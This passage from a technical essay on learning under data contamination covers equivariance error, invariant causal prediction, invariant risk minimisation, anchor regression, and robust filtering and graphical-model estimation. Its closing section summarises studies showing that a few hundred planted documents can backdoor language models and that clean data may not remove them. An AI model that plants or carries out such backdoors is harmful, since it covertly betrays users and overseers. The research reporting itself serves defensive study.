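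*The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) explains that ordinary nonlinear steps also cause aliasing. For example, setting negative values to zero turns a smooth wave into one with sharp corners, which contains finer waves than the grid can hold. When the image moves, those waves move by the wrong amount. On a grid with 100 samples, a wave of 60 cycles looks like one of 40 cycles that moves in the opposite direction, two thirds as far as it should.

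An image with no detail finer than the grid has no aliasing error. For other images, the error grows with the strength of the fine detail. A network that aliases is therefore equivariant on some inputs but not on others, so its average error depends on the input distribution. Contaminating smooth photographs with 1 percent fine stripes would increase that average.

To measure *equivariance error*, Gruver and colleagues transform the input by a small amount s, undo the transformation on the output, and see how fast the result changes:

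Lf(x) = d/ds [ T′₋ₛ f(Tₛ x) ] at s = 0.

This is the *Lie derivative*. Its average squared length over the data, divided by the number of outputs, is the *local equivariance error*. Because s can be a fraction of a pixel, the measure detects aliasing that tests with whole-pixel shifts miss. The Lie derivative obeys the chain rule, so the network's total is a sum of one contribution per layer, and later layers magnify or reduce each contribution.

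On 100 images, much of the equivariance error in convolutional networks came from downsampling and nonlinear steps. In vision transformers, the largest source was the step that cuts an image into patches. Across hundreds of pretrained models, larger and more accurate ones tended to be more equivariant, whatever their architecture. After training, some transformers were more equivariant to translation than convolutional networks, which are designed to have this symmetry.

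### Symmetry learned from data

The usual way to teach a model a symmetry is *data augmentation*, which adds randomly transformed copies of the training examples. Models seem to learn the symmetry quickly this way. In *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (2025), Shen, Nowara and colleagues trained networks without built-in symmetry on molecular tasks. Within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps, imperfect symmetry accounted for at most 2 percent of the loss on held-out data.

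Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, applied a stricter test to 64 pretrained models that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. Rotating the atoms should leave the energy unchanged and rotate the forces in the same way. In models with this symmetry built in, the deviation is no larger than rounding error, but it is larger in models that learned the symmetry from augmented data.

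The two tests use different scales. Hänseroth and Dreßler convert a deviation d into a score exp(−d/λ), where λ is a sensitivity they chose. A deviation of 7λ gives a score of about 0.001 out of 1, but if λ is small enough, that deviation can be a small part of the total loss.

The appropriate scale depends on the use. For a single prediction, 2 percent of the loss hardly matters, but small violations can add up in a long simulation. Hänseroth and Dreßler point out that a stress forbidden by symmetry can slowly twist a simulated crystal out of shape, and an average error over separate snapshots doesn't reveal this. *Exact equivariance, kept through training* compared models on 288 tasks in which each output affects the next input. The network with built-in symmetry performed equally well at every orientation, but a network trained with augmentation did not.

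Further augmentation reduces the error slowly. According to *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), the error falls as one over the square root of the number of random copies, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many copies. Some symmetries are much easier to learn than others. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) notes that inversion (reflecting every atom through a point) requires only one extra copy of each structure. But 20 identical atoms can be listed in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and nearly all modern models of this kind have the symmetry under reordering built in.

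Another option is to average a finished model's predictions over transformed inputs. Suppose the input is 20 numbers whose signs shouldn't matter, so there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sign patterns. Tahmasebi and Weber (2025), in *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry*, prove that for a rich enough class of functions, exact invariance requires averaging over every sign pattern. But by their bound, averaging over about 5,100 random patterns is enough to reduce the mean squared asymmetry to 1 percent of its original size with 99 percent probability. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of transformations.

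That saving applies to an average over inputs. If the averaged prediction must be accurate at a given input for every function of limited steepness, then in the worst case the number of patterns needed is again proportional to the number of transformations.

A small average error can include large errors on rare inputs. A mean squared error of 0.0001 may mean an error of 0.01 on every input, or an error of 1 on one input in 10,000 and none elsewhere. In the second case, contamination at rate ε = 0.01 that consists only of the bad inputs raises the mean squared error to about 0.01, roughly a hundred times its previous value. If the error on rare inputs is unbounded, the mean squared error after contamination is also unbounded. A symmetry that was learned from data and holds well on a test set can therefore fail badly when the distribution of inputs changes slightly, whereas a symmetry that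 holds for every input continues to hold.

### When the true symmetry is imperfect

An exactly invariant model makes unavoidable errors when the quantity it predicts is only nearly symmetric. A model that is invariant under reflection gives the same answer for an image and its mirror image. If the correct values differ by d, the model is wrong by at least d/2 on one of them, however much data it is trained on. For example, nearly everyone's heart is on the left, but a reflection-invariant classifier cannot distinguish a chest X-ray of the rare patient with mirrored organs from a reversed X-ray of anyone else.

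*Certified World Models* (2026) measures this effect in a simulated physical system whose rotational symmetry can be broken by a chosen amount. The models were trained on one wedge of directions and tested on the full circle. With perfect symmetry, the equivariant model's error outside the wedge was 68 to 320 times smaller than an ordinary model's. Its error rose smoothly as the symmetry was broken, but stayed below the ordinary model's until the measured symmetry defect reached between 0.01 and 0.06, depending on the random seed. A slightly wrong symmetry can therefore be much better than none, at least when the model has to extrapolate. The experiment covers one simple system, so the threshold itself probably doesn't carry over to others.

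A softer approach penalises departures from symmetry without forbidding them. *Approximate Equivariance via Projection-based Regularisation* (2026) tested this on simulated plumes. The penalty improved predictions substantially where rotation or scaling symmetry was broken, and did not worsen them where translation symmetry approximately held. For molecules, there is less reason to accept an approximation because rotational symmetry is a law of physics, although leaving the symmetry out of a model can make it easier to train.

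### Invariance across environments

Suppose Y is an outcome, such as how long a patient takes to recover, and the data come from several *environments*, such as hospitals. A set S of predictors is invariant if the distribution of Y given those predictors, X_S, is the same in every environment. This means that Y is independent of the environment E given X_S. Because this is a conditional independence, slight contamination of one environment can break it.

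*Invariant causal prediction*, the method of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, uses invariance to look for causes. The direct causes of Y form an invariant set, provided that the environments don't act directly on Y and no hidden variable confounds the relationship between Y and its causes. The method tests every set of predictors for invariance and returns only the predictors that belong to all the sets it does not reject. It can return a false cause only if it rejects the true set, which happens at most 5 percent of the time with a valid test at the 5 percent level.

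In simulations with 100 different settings, the method's error rate stayed within that limit, while every competitor's error rate reached 40 percent or more in some settings. In exchange, the method missed some causes. It was the best at recovering the exact set of causes in 23 settings, and a rival method was best in 54.

*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) proves that, under two conditions on the environments, the invariant sets are exactly those that include all the direct causes of Y and none of its effects. But testing for these sets is difficult because conditional independence given a continuous variable has no general test. In Patel's experiments, two natural tests had badly wrong error rates, and even the one Patel chose rejected true hypotheses too often.

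Peters and colleagues offer a simple approximate test. It fits one regression to all the data and checks whether the prediction errors have the same mean and variance in each environment. Consider two environments with 10,000 records each, where the prediction errors for the true causes have a standard deviation of 1 and their observed means differ by 0.05. The standard error of the difference is √(1/10,000 + 1/10,000) = 0.0141, so

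z = 0.05 / 0.0141 ≈ 3.5.

The p-value is 0.0004, or 0.0016 after the method corrects for multiple tests. The method thus rejects the true set of causes over a shift that may have no practical importance.

If the method also rejects every other set, it reports no causes, which is safe but uninformative. If it accepts a wrong set, it may report a variable that is not a direct cause. Peters and colleagues show that, under some assumptions, the reported variables are still causes of Y, though possibly indirect ones. They also suggest a weaker hypothesis that lets a limited number of environments violate invariance by any amount. This suits a study with one bad hospital, but not one in which every hospital is slightly different.

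### Testing for approximate invariance

The null hypothesis of an *equivalence test* is that the shift is at least some margin, here 0.1, rather than that it is zero. Rejecting it supports the claim that the shift is smaller than the margin. The observed shift is 0.05, so z is again (0.1 − 0.05)/0.0141 ≈ 3.5, and the test easily rejects the null hypothesis. The 95 percent confidence interval for the shift runs from 0.022 to 0.078. It excludes zero and lies inside the margin, so the same data refute exact invariance and support approximate invariance.

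With 100 records per environment, the same observed shift gives z = 0.35 in both tests. The test of exact invariance then does not reject it, but only because the sample is small, and the equivalence test correctly fails to confirm that the shift is below 0.1. If the true shift is 0.05, the equivalence test needs about 6,900 records per environment to have a 90 percent chance of confirming this.

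To keep its guarantee, invariant causal prediction needs a different test that rejects a set only when the data show a shift greater than 0.1. The true set then passes the test despite small violations of invariance. However, a set that omits a real cause may also have a shift below 0.1, and if it passes, the method no longer reports that cause. Patel shows that even the exact version can recover the causes from a finite sample only if a margin separates the non-invariant sets from invariance. With a tolerance of 0.1, that margin must exceed 0.1.

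These calculations concern only the mean. If 1 percent of the records in one hospital are wrong by 5 standard deviations, the mean shifts by 0.05 standard deviations, but the variance rises by about a quarter, which a test of equal variances would detect more easily. Larger errors in the same share of records can shift the mean beyond any reasonable margin. As calculated earlier, the median of normally distributed errors shifts by at most 0.013, so an equivalence test on medians with a margin of 0.1 can tolerate this contamination wherever the bad values lie.

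### Invariant risk minimisation

Searching through sets of predictors makes little sense for photographs, where no single pixel is a cause of anything. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give the example of a classifier that recognises cows by their green pastures and fails on cows at the beach. They propose learning a *representation* Φ of the input such that one and the same classifier w, applied to Φ, is optimal in every training environment. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) picks the pair with the lowest total error that meets this condition:

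minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), where w minimises Rₑ(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every e.

Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. The condition is weaker than the one in invariant causal prediction because, for squared error, it requires only the conditional mean of Y, not its whole conditional distribution, to be the same in every environment.

In a simple example, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. Y is X₁ plus noise, and X₂ is Y plus noise with variance 1. X₁ and the noise in Y each have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. An ordinary regression of Y on X₁ and X₂ relies mostly on X₂, with a weight of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, so it fails if something later disturbs X₂.

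For a linear prediction aX₁ + bX₂, the IRM condition is that scaling the prediction up or down cannot reduce the error in either environment. This works out as

a² + 2ab + (2 + 1/s)b² = a + 2b.

Subtracting the equation for s = 20 from the one for s = 10 gives b²/20 = 0, so b = 0 and a is 0 or 1. The IRM solution is a = 1, which is the causal answer.

Now suppose the effect of X₁ on Y is 1 percent weaker or stronger in the second environment. Solving the two equations again gives the following.

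| Effect of X₁ on Y in the second environment | Best permitted weight on X₁ | Best permitted weight on X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A 1 percent violation either brings back much of the reliance on X₂ or leaves only predictions that are practically zero. These are the solutions for unlimited data, so sampling noise is not the cause. The curves that the two equations describe touch without crossing at the causal answer, so if one curve shifts slightly, they either cross at two points some distance away or no longer meet there.

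In practice nobody solves the exact problem. Arjovsky and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty, and they found that the choice of penalty matters greatly. One obvious choice, the squared distance between w and the best classifier in each environment, is zero at the causal solution. But if the representation includes 0.01 × X₂, the best classifier in the first environment multiplies that term by 91 to compensate, and the penalty rises to about 8,300. A penalty that measures how far w fails the equations for an optimal classifier is only 0.01 for the same representation.

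Their practical method, IRMv1, fixes the classifier at w = 1 and minimises

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (dRₑ(w · Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ].

A finite λ removes the jumps but no longer enforces invariance. In the example without any violation, giving X₂ a small coefficient b reduces the error in proportion to b, while the penalty grows only as b⁴. Even with λ at a million, the best b is about 0.026.

### Criticisms and replies

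Later work found that a small penalty does not ensure invariance in new environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a predictor that agrees with the best invariant one on nearly all the training inputs and with the ordinary fit on the rest. Its penalty is tiny, but in environments far enough from the training ones it uses the misleading features as the ordinary fit does. As with learned symmetries, the average error can be small even when the model fails completely on rare inputs.

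A second criticism is that simplifying IRM to use a linear classifier can make it miss natural invariances. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that this linear form, which includes IRMv1, can do so even in problems very close to the ones that motivated IRM, and can then do worse in new environments than ordinary training. Even when IRM finds the right invariances, it can select a poor predictor because the loss itself differs between environments.

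IRM has had mixed results in practice. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites a study of language tasks that found little improvement over ordinary training. IRM also needs misleading correlations to differ between training environments, because a shortcut that works equally well in all of them looks just like a real cause. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text, creates this variation deliberately.

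Several replies keep the idea but change the method. One limits how much information the representation may carry, which *DeconDTN-Toolkit* describes as a remedy for cases where the invariant features determine the label completely. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* treats the environments as players in a game and reports similar or better accuracy with much less variation between runs. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes MRI, a "reciprocal twin" of IRM, and runs both IRMv1 and MRI with two optimisers on a task with coloured digits, in which colour is a misleading clue. The following table gives the losses from both optimisers for IRMv1 and from the better one for MRI.

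| Method | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| IRMv1, first optimiser | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| IRMv1, second optimiser | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| MRI, second optimiser | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Ideal predictor | 0.22 | 0.24 |

A model that gives both labels a probability of 50 percent for every image has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. With the first optimiser, IRMv1 apparently found such a predictor, which is perfectly invariant but useless. The second optimiser did much better with the same objective, so IRM's poor results are partly due to the difficulty of optimising it. The twin came close to the ideal here, but on a harder version of the task it improved only slightly on IRMv1, with a test loss of 0.64 against 0.69.

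### Anchor regression

A different response is to stop requiring invariance under arbitrarily large changes. *Anchor regression*, which Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, introduced, protects a linear prediction against shifts of limited strength. The *anchor* is a variable that records where the data came from, such as a hospital or an experimental batch. For separate environments, the method chooses the coefficients b that minimise

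Σₑ wₑ σₑ²(b) + γ Σₑ wₑ μₑ(b)²,

where wₑ is the environment's share of the data, and μₑ and σₑ² are the mean and variance of the prediction errors in it. With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ penalises differences between environments more heavily, and as γ goes to infinity the mean errors are forced as close to zero as possible.

If the data follow a linear causal model in which the anchor shifts some of the variables, the penalised loss above exactly equals the largest expected squared error over a set of new shifts, so minimising the loss minimises this worst-case error. The set contains shifts in the same directions as those in the training data and up to √γ times their typical size.

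In one of their examples, the anchor A is +1 or −1, a hidden variable H affects both X and Y, and

X = A + H + noise, Y = X + 2H + noise,

with H and both noise terms standard normal. The causal effect of X on Y is 1. The anchor regression coefficient works out as (4 + γ)/(2 + γ), which is 1.67 for least squares and 1.29 for γ = 5. The expected squared error depends on how far a new environment shifts X.

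| Shift in X | Least squares (1.67) | Anchor regression, γ = 5 (1.29) | Causal coefficient (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5 |
| 1, as in training | 3.7 | 4.1 | 5 |
| 2.24 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 10 | 47.7 | 12.2 | 5 |

The causal coefficient is perfectly stable, but it is the best of the three only for shifts above about 3.5. Anchor regression with γ = 5 minimizes the worst-case error over shifts up to √5 ≈ 2.24.

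Anchor regression also tolerates slight violations of invariance. Suppose A has a direct effect of 0.05 on Y, so the causal coefficient no longer gives errors with equal means. With γ = 5, the anchor coefficient changes only from 1.286 to 1.321. The theorem still applies because it allows the anchor to affect Y and H directly, though the shifts it covers now include that direct effect. However, the method no longer identifies the causal effect. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) extends the method to boosted decision trees for hospital data, where the aim is to predict in new hospitals rather than to learn causes.

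The guarantee doesn't cover shifts in directions that never varied during training, and more general shifts need a different kind of bound. It also handles rare environments poorly, because it depends on the size of the training shifts only through an average. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) gives an example in which 90 percent of the data have shifts of size 1 in one direction and 10 percent have shifts of size 3 in another. The mean square is 0.9 in both directions, so protecting against the rare shifts, whose square is 9, requires γ = 10. This reduces accuracy because it also protects against shifts of size 3 in the common direction, where the shifts are only of size 1.

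Londschien's version replaces the average of the squared mean errors with their average over the worst fraction α of the data. With α = 0.1, it covers the rare shifts at γ = 1. Both versions require the environment label of each record, which the analyst doesn't have under Huber's model.

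## Learning structure from contaminated training data

Given enough data, an analyst who can't tell good training records from bad ones can learn the contaminated distribution P′ to any accuracy. But the analyst usually wants the structure of the clean part P, which can be different. For example, with 1 percent contamination at (1, 1), the two independent fair bits from earlier share 0.00007 bits of information, so a method that links any two dependent variables will eventually link them. More data will only strengthen the evidence for this link, which is correct for P′ but not for P.

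The analyst has to infer P from P′. Any distribution that nowhere exceeds P′/(1 − ε) could be P, because Q can account for the remainder. For the two bits, both the independent distribution and the dependent distribution P′ meet this condition, and the analyst cannot tell which is P, however much data is available. Choosing between them requires a further assumption, such as that any real dependence between the bits would be stronger than the dependence in P′.

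### An error that more data cannot remove

As we saw earlier, contamination at ε = 0.01 can make two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 indistinguishable if their means are −0.0127 and 0.0127, a difference of about 0.025. Call their densities p₁ and p₂. If p₁ is the true one, the adversary adds probability wherever p₂ is larger, just enough to make up the difference. If p₂ is the true one, the adversary does the reverse. Both mixtures then have the density

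(1 − ε) · max(p₁(x), p₂(x)).

This integrates to 1 because the total variation distance between the two clean distributions is ε/(1 − ε). Since the mixtures are identical, more observations do not help determine which mean is correct.

Removing outliers doesn't help because the data contain none. When the true mean is −0.0127, the contaminating values are all positive, and 90 percent of them lie between about 0.3 and 2.5.

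The resulting lower bound on the error, 0.0127, is half the modulus of continuity at distance ε/(1 − ε), because the modulus measures how far apart two clean distributions can be when contamination makes them indistinguishable. An adversary who can delete probability as well as add it can make distributions at distance 2ε indistinguishable, which raises the bound to 0.025.

A link between two variables can also be too weak to detect under contamination. Two standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.03 are at a total variation distance of about 0.0095 from two independent ones. At ε = 0.01, an adversary can make the two cases identical, so no method can tell whether the link exists.

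### The filter algorithm

With many variables, an adversary can cause a small error in the estimate for each one, and the errors add up. Suppose the clean data are 100 independent standard normal variables, and 1 percent of the records have the value 2 for every variable. A value of 2 is not unusual, and the variance of each variable rises only from 1 to 1.03. But the mean of each variable shifts by 0.02, which moves the mean vector a distance of 0.2. Using the median of each variable instead reduces this distance to 0.127.

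The contamination is easy to see in another direction, the sum of all the variables divided by 10. This scaled sum has standard deviation 1 for clean records but equals 20 for every bad record, which raises its variance from 1 to about 5.

Cheng and Lin (2021), in *Robust Learning of Fixed-Structure Bayesian Networks in Nearly-Linear Time*, describe this as the key observation behind efficient robust estimation. If bad records make up a fraction ε of the data and lie at distance t in some direction, they shift the mean by εt but raise the variance by about εt². So if the variance exceeds its expected value by λ, the mean has shifted by at most about √(ελ). The *filter algorithm* deletes records until the variance is close to its expected value in every direction:

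1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the remaining records.
2. Find the direction in which the variance exceeds its expected value by the most.
3. If the excess is at most a constant times ε log(1/ε), stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each record lies from the mean in that direction. Find a distance beyond which there are more than twice as many records as clean data would put there. Delete the records beyond it and go back to step 1.

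More than half of the records deleted in each round are bad, so the algorithm deletes at most about twice as many records as the adversary corrupted. This limit also means it eventually stops. In the example, the algorithm would find the diagonal direction in the first round and delete the records near 20.

Step 3 has to tolerate some excess variance because an adversary who can delete records can hide it. Deleting the most extreme 1 percent of normal data in one direction lowers the variance in that direction by about 0.075, and bad records can then raise it back to 1 without being detected. With an excess of ε log(1/ε), the bound √(ελ) becomes ε√log(1/ε), which is about 0.02 at ε = 0.01, ignoring constants. This bound requires knowing the covariance of clean data. If the analyst knows only that the variance is at most some constant, λ can be as large as a constant too, and the error bound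 is of order √ε, or about 0.1.

| Method | Worst error with unlimited data | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | no limit | fast |
| Median of each variable | grows like ε√d for d variables | fast |
| Tukey's median | of order ε | no fast algorithm expected for the worst case |
| Filter | of order ε√log(1/ε) | polynomial time |

The filter therefore comes within a slowly growing factor of the floor without the long computation that Tukey's median requires. In some other problems, the known fast methods need much more data than slow ones. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (Adil, Błasiok and colleagues, 2026) studies linear regression with d normally distributed predictors whose covariance is unknown. An exponential-time method reaches an error of order ε with about d/ε² records. The known polynomial-time methods that come close to this error need about d²/ε², which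 for 1,000 predictors is a thousand times as many.

Their own fast algorithm needs a number of records proportional to d, apart from logarithmic factors, but its error is of order √(εκ), where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance of the predictors over all directions. At ε = 0.01 and κ = 10, √(εκ) is 0.32, while ε log(1/ε) is 0.046. The algorithm also works only if εκ is below some constant.

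Adil and colleagues prove that a large class of efficient algorithms, those that use the data only through noisy averages, cannot do better without the equivalent of about d² records. This is evidence of a real barrier, but it isn't conclusive, because bounds of this type can be too pessimistic, as Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) point out in *High-Dimensional Statistics*. In one problem with data in p dimensions, such bounds imply that an algorithm needs at least p³ samples, although an efficient method succeeds with p².

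### Bayesian networks with a known graph

A *Bayesian network* consists of a graph with arrows between variables, as in a causal diagram, and a table of probabilities. For every variable, the table gives the probability of each value for every combination of values of its parents, the variables with arrows into it. For example, if a lawn's wetness depends on rain and a sprinkler, the table has four entries for a wet lawn, one for each combination of rain or no rain and sprinkler on or off. With clean data and a known graph, one can estimate the entries by counting.

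*Robust Learning of Fixed-Structure Bayesian Networks* (Cheng, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2018) presents the first efficient method whose error under contamination does not grow with the number of variables. The method turns each record into a list with one number for each entry of the conditional probability table. The lawn has four entries, one for each combination of rain and sprinkler, and a record from a rainy day with the sprinkler off gives information about only one of them. The method writes the observed value there and fills the other three with their current estimates.

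If the estimates are correct and the data are clean, the conditional independences in the graph make the numbers in this list uncorrelated with each other. A direction with unexpectedly large variance is therefore a sign of contamination, and the filter can delete the records responsible. The independences no longer hold exactly in the contaminated data, but the method only needs them to hold in the clean part, because the filter looks for departures from the lack of correlation they imply there.

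Let α be the probability of the rarest combination of parent values, and suppose every entry in the table lies between c and 1 − c. The total variation distance between the true network and the estimated one is then at most of order

ε √log(1/ε) / (αc),

provided that α is at least of order ε√log(1/ε)/c. The number of records required is about m/ε², where m is the number of entries in the table, and this is close to the number needed without contamination.

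The bound depends on α because contamination has more effect on rare combinations of parent values. If only 1 percent of clean records have a certain combination, contamination at ε = 0.01 can supply half of all the records that have it. Even for common combinations, the bound is weak at moderate contamination rates. With α = c = 0.25 and ε = 0.01, it is 0.34 before any constant.

The method did much better in experiments. Cheng and colleagues used ALARM, a medical monitoring network that has 820 table entries when written with yes-or-no variables. They drew a million records and replaced between 5 and 40 percent of them with records from a random network. The filter had a smaller error than both plain counting and RANSAC, an older method that fits the model to many random subsets and picks the best fit, even though they let RANSAC use the true answer to pick. Across the experiments, the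 filter's error was almost the same as that of counting only the good records, although ALARM doesn't satisfy the assumption about c. But the bad records came from fixed distributions, not from an adversary who knew the algorithm, so the results don't show how the filter performs in the worst case.

Cheng and Lin later reduced the running time by a factor of at least d/ε for d variables. They showed that the problem reduces to estimating means, so an algorithm can use any good robust mean estimator for most of the computation. They also note that an error of order ε is unavoidable even in a network with one variable.

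These methods assume the graph is known, so they can't be used to check whether an arrow belongs in it. Cheng and colleagues left the case of an unknown graph as an open problem.

### When the graph can be recovered exactly

A simpler kind of graph has no arrows and links two variables unless they are conditionally independent given all the others. For data from a multivariate normal distribution, the *precision matrix* (the inverse of the covariance matrix) gives this graph, because the entry for a pair of variables is zero exactly when the pair has no link.

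Contamination makes it impossible to estimate this matrix exactly, but the graph can sometimes still be recovered exactly. Suppose every estimated entry is within 0.05 of the true one, and every true entry is either zero or larger than 0.1 in absolute value. Then treating estimates of at most 0.05 in absolute value as zero recovers every link and adds no false ones. This works because every nonzero entry is more than twice the largest possible estimation error.

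Loh and Tan (2015), in *High-dimensional robust precision matrix estimation*, show how large the margin needs to be when contamination affects single cells of the data table. This kind of contamination soon leaves few clean records. At a rate of 1 percent per cell, fewer than half of the records are entirely clean once there are 69 variables. Loh and Tan therefore measure each variable's spread by a median and each pair's correlation by *Kendall's tau*, which counts how often two records are in the same order on both variables. They put the results into the *graphical lasso*, a standard method that fits a precision matrix while penalising non-zero entries. With n records and p variables, each entry of the estimate has an error of order

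√(log p / n) + ε.

The estimated graph also has no false links under a condition that limits how strongly unlinked pairs resemble linked ones. As n grows, the first term disappears and the second remains, so the estimate may miss true links whose entries are smaller than some multiple of ε. That multiple can be large. For variables with standard deviation 1, the proved bound on the covariance error includes a term of 268ε, which is 2.7 at ε = 0.01, although no true covariance between such variables can exceed 1. The theorem shows how the error depends on ε but doesn't give a usable threshold.

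### Hidden variables and outliers together

A hidden common cause can link nearly every pair of observed variables. Peng and Shen (2026) study this problem under Huber contamination in *Robust Latent Variable Graphical Models*. They write the precision matrix as S − L. S has few non-zero entries and contains the links that remain after accounting for the hidden variables. L has low rank, so it describes only a few hidden influences, each of which may affect many variables.

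Their estimator gives each record x the weight exp(−‖x‖²/(2s²)), so records far from the centre count for almost nothing. For normal data centred at zero, this weighting adds 1/s² to each diagonal entry of the precision matrix and changes nothing else, so the graph stays exactly the same. The estimator then fits S and L together, with a penalty λ on links and another on hidden influences. Peng and Shen prove that it finds the exact graph, the sign of every link and the exact number of hidden influences if the following conditions hold:

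- Every non-zero entry of S off the diagonal is larger than 2κλ, where κ measures how much the fit magnifies errors in the covariances.
- λ is at least 12 times the combined effect of sampling noise and contamination on the covariances.
- Every hidden influence is strong enough to stand out from the noise.
- Each variable has few direct links, and each hidden influence is spread over many variables, as otherwise S and L would be hard to tell apart.
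- There are enough records, a number that grows with the square of the number of variables.

The second condition is very demanding. For 100 independent standard normal variables with the recommended weighting, Peng and Shen's bound on the effect of contamination is about 2.5 at ε = 0.01, so λ has to be about 30. The links in their simulations ranged in size from 0.2 to 0.4. If κ is near 1, the theorem covers a link of 0.4 only when ε is below about 0.00007, even with unlimited data. The simulations used contamination of 5 percent or more, so they test the estimator far outside the theorem's range.

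One set of simulations had 100 variables, 400 records and three hidden influences. Outliers made up 10 percent of the records and were far from the rest. The link score in the table is 1 if the estimated links exactly match the true ones.

| Version of the estimator | Link score, clean data | Link score, 10% outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Without weighting | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| Without hidden variables | 0.63 | 0.60 |

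Weighting barely lowers the score on clean data and prevents it from collapsing on contaminated data, but a score of 0.83 still falls short of exact recovery. In a single run with 50 variables, the complete estimator reported 24 false links. It did better on the hidden influences, finding the right number in 93 percent of runs.

The estimator is weakest against outliers at a moderate distance, because the weighting barely reduces their influence. Peng and Shen prove that the error these outliers cause can grow in proportion to ε times the total variance of all the variables, whereas the error of the best possible estimators depends only on the largest variance in any direction. In the simulations, a competing estimator based on Kendall's tau was more accurate once such outliers exceeded about 7 percent.

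If all the outliers sit at one point, the weighted mixture has the same links in S as the clean distribution, but L can gain a hidden influence. This is because the label that records whether an observation came from P or Q is itself a hidden common cause, and the model represents it as one. With 5 percent of the records at one point, the estimator returned four hidden influences instead of three over a range of moderate distances. An analyst could therefore get the graph right and still infer an extra hidden cause.

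Brain scans provide a test on real data, because head movements spoil some of the images. If movement had no effect on the estimated links between brain regions, about 5 percent of the links would still show a statistically significant association with movement by chance. The figure was 31.5 percent for the ordinary graphical lasso and 10.8 percent for Peng and Shen's method. The method therefore reduces the effect of movement but doesn't remove it, perhaps because movement also affects images that don't look like outliers.

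### Planted documents in language models

Language models learn from text published on the internet. An attacker can plant documents there to teach a model a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only in certain circumstances. Most earlier research assumed that the attacker controls some percentage of the training data, as in Huber's model.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested whether attackers need to plant more documents to backdoor larger models. In models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, about 250 planted documents were enough to create a backdoor at every size, while 100 were not. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training data and only 0.00016 percent of the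 largest model's.

Anthropic describes the backdoors as simple ones that trigger low-stakes behaviour. The study doesn't show that the number stays constant for more complex behaviour or for much larger models.

凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a November 2026 study by researchers at Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, keeping the share of planted documents at 0.1 percent. Larger models were more susceptible, and later training on clean data did not reliably remove the backdoor. In the largest model, the backdoor behavior appeared at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of the relevant test prompts. It never appeared in response to ordinary requests. If the larger models also trained on more text, they saw more planted documents, which would fit the earlier finding that their number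 matters more than their share.

In the other study, *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a smaller share of poisoned data can do more harm. After fine-tuning on poisoned examples alone, one model misbehaved in 7 percent of responses under the relevant instructions, about as often as before. When they added clean examples until only 20 percent of the data were poisoned, the rate rose to 16 percent. Their explanation is that without clean examples for contrast, the model has no reason to connect the bad behaviour with the feature that marks the poisoned examples. The experiments used small models and datasets built for the purpose, so it is unclear how often this happens in practice.

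This is consistent with the theory of contamination. The worst-case damage ω(ε) can never fall as ε rises, because an adversary who may contaminate more of the data can fill the extra share with copies of clean data. But for a fixed Q, the damage can rise or fall as clean data dilute Q. Finding that a batch of suspicious documents has no effect by itself is therefore weak evidence that it will have no effect in a larger dataset.

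### What a tolerated fraction means

Many robust methods guarantee a small error as long as the share of bad data does not exceed a limit, such as 1 percent. For the largest model in the 2025 study, 1 percent of the training data would be about 1.6 million documents the size of the planted ones. The attack succeeded with 250, far below this limit.

The guarantee could still hold, because it typically limits an error averaged over the whole distribution. A backdoor changes the model's behaviour only in circumstances that are very rare in clean data, so it has almost no effect on that average. Rare combinations of parent values in a Bayesian network cause the same difficulty. If a circumstance has probability α in clean data and all the contamination falls there, the contaminated share of the data for that circumstance is about ε/(α + ε). When α is zero, that share is 100 percent for every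 ε above zero, because the planted documents are the only training data for that circumstance.

A tolerated fraction is therefore informative about rare circumstances only if it is small compared with their probability. It is also a poor measure of the attacker's effort. If the fraction is fixed, the number of tolerated documents grows in proportion to the dataset, which makes a larger dataset look safer. In the 2025 study, the number of documents the attacker needed hardly grew. For simple backdoors, a limit on the number of documents from untrusted sources would be more relevant than a limit on their share, though nobody has proved such a guarantee for language models.

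## Safety guarantees that weaken by a known amount

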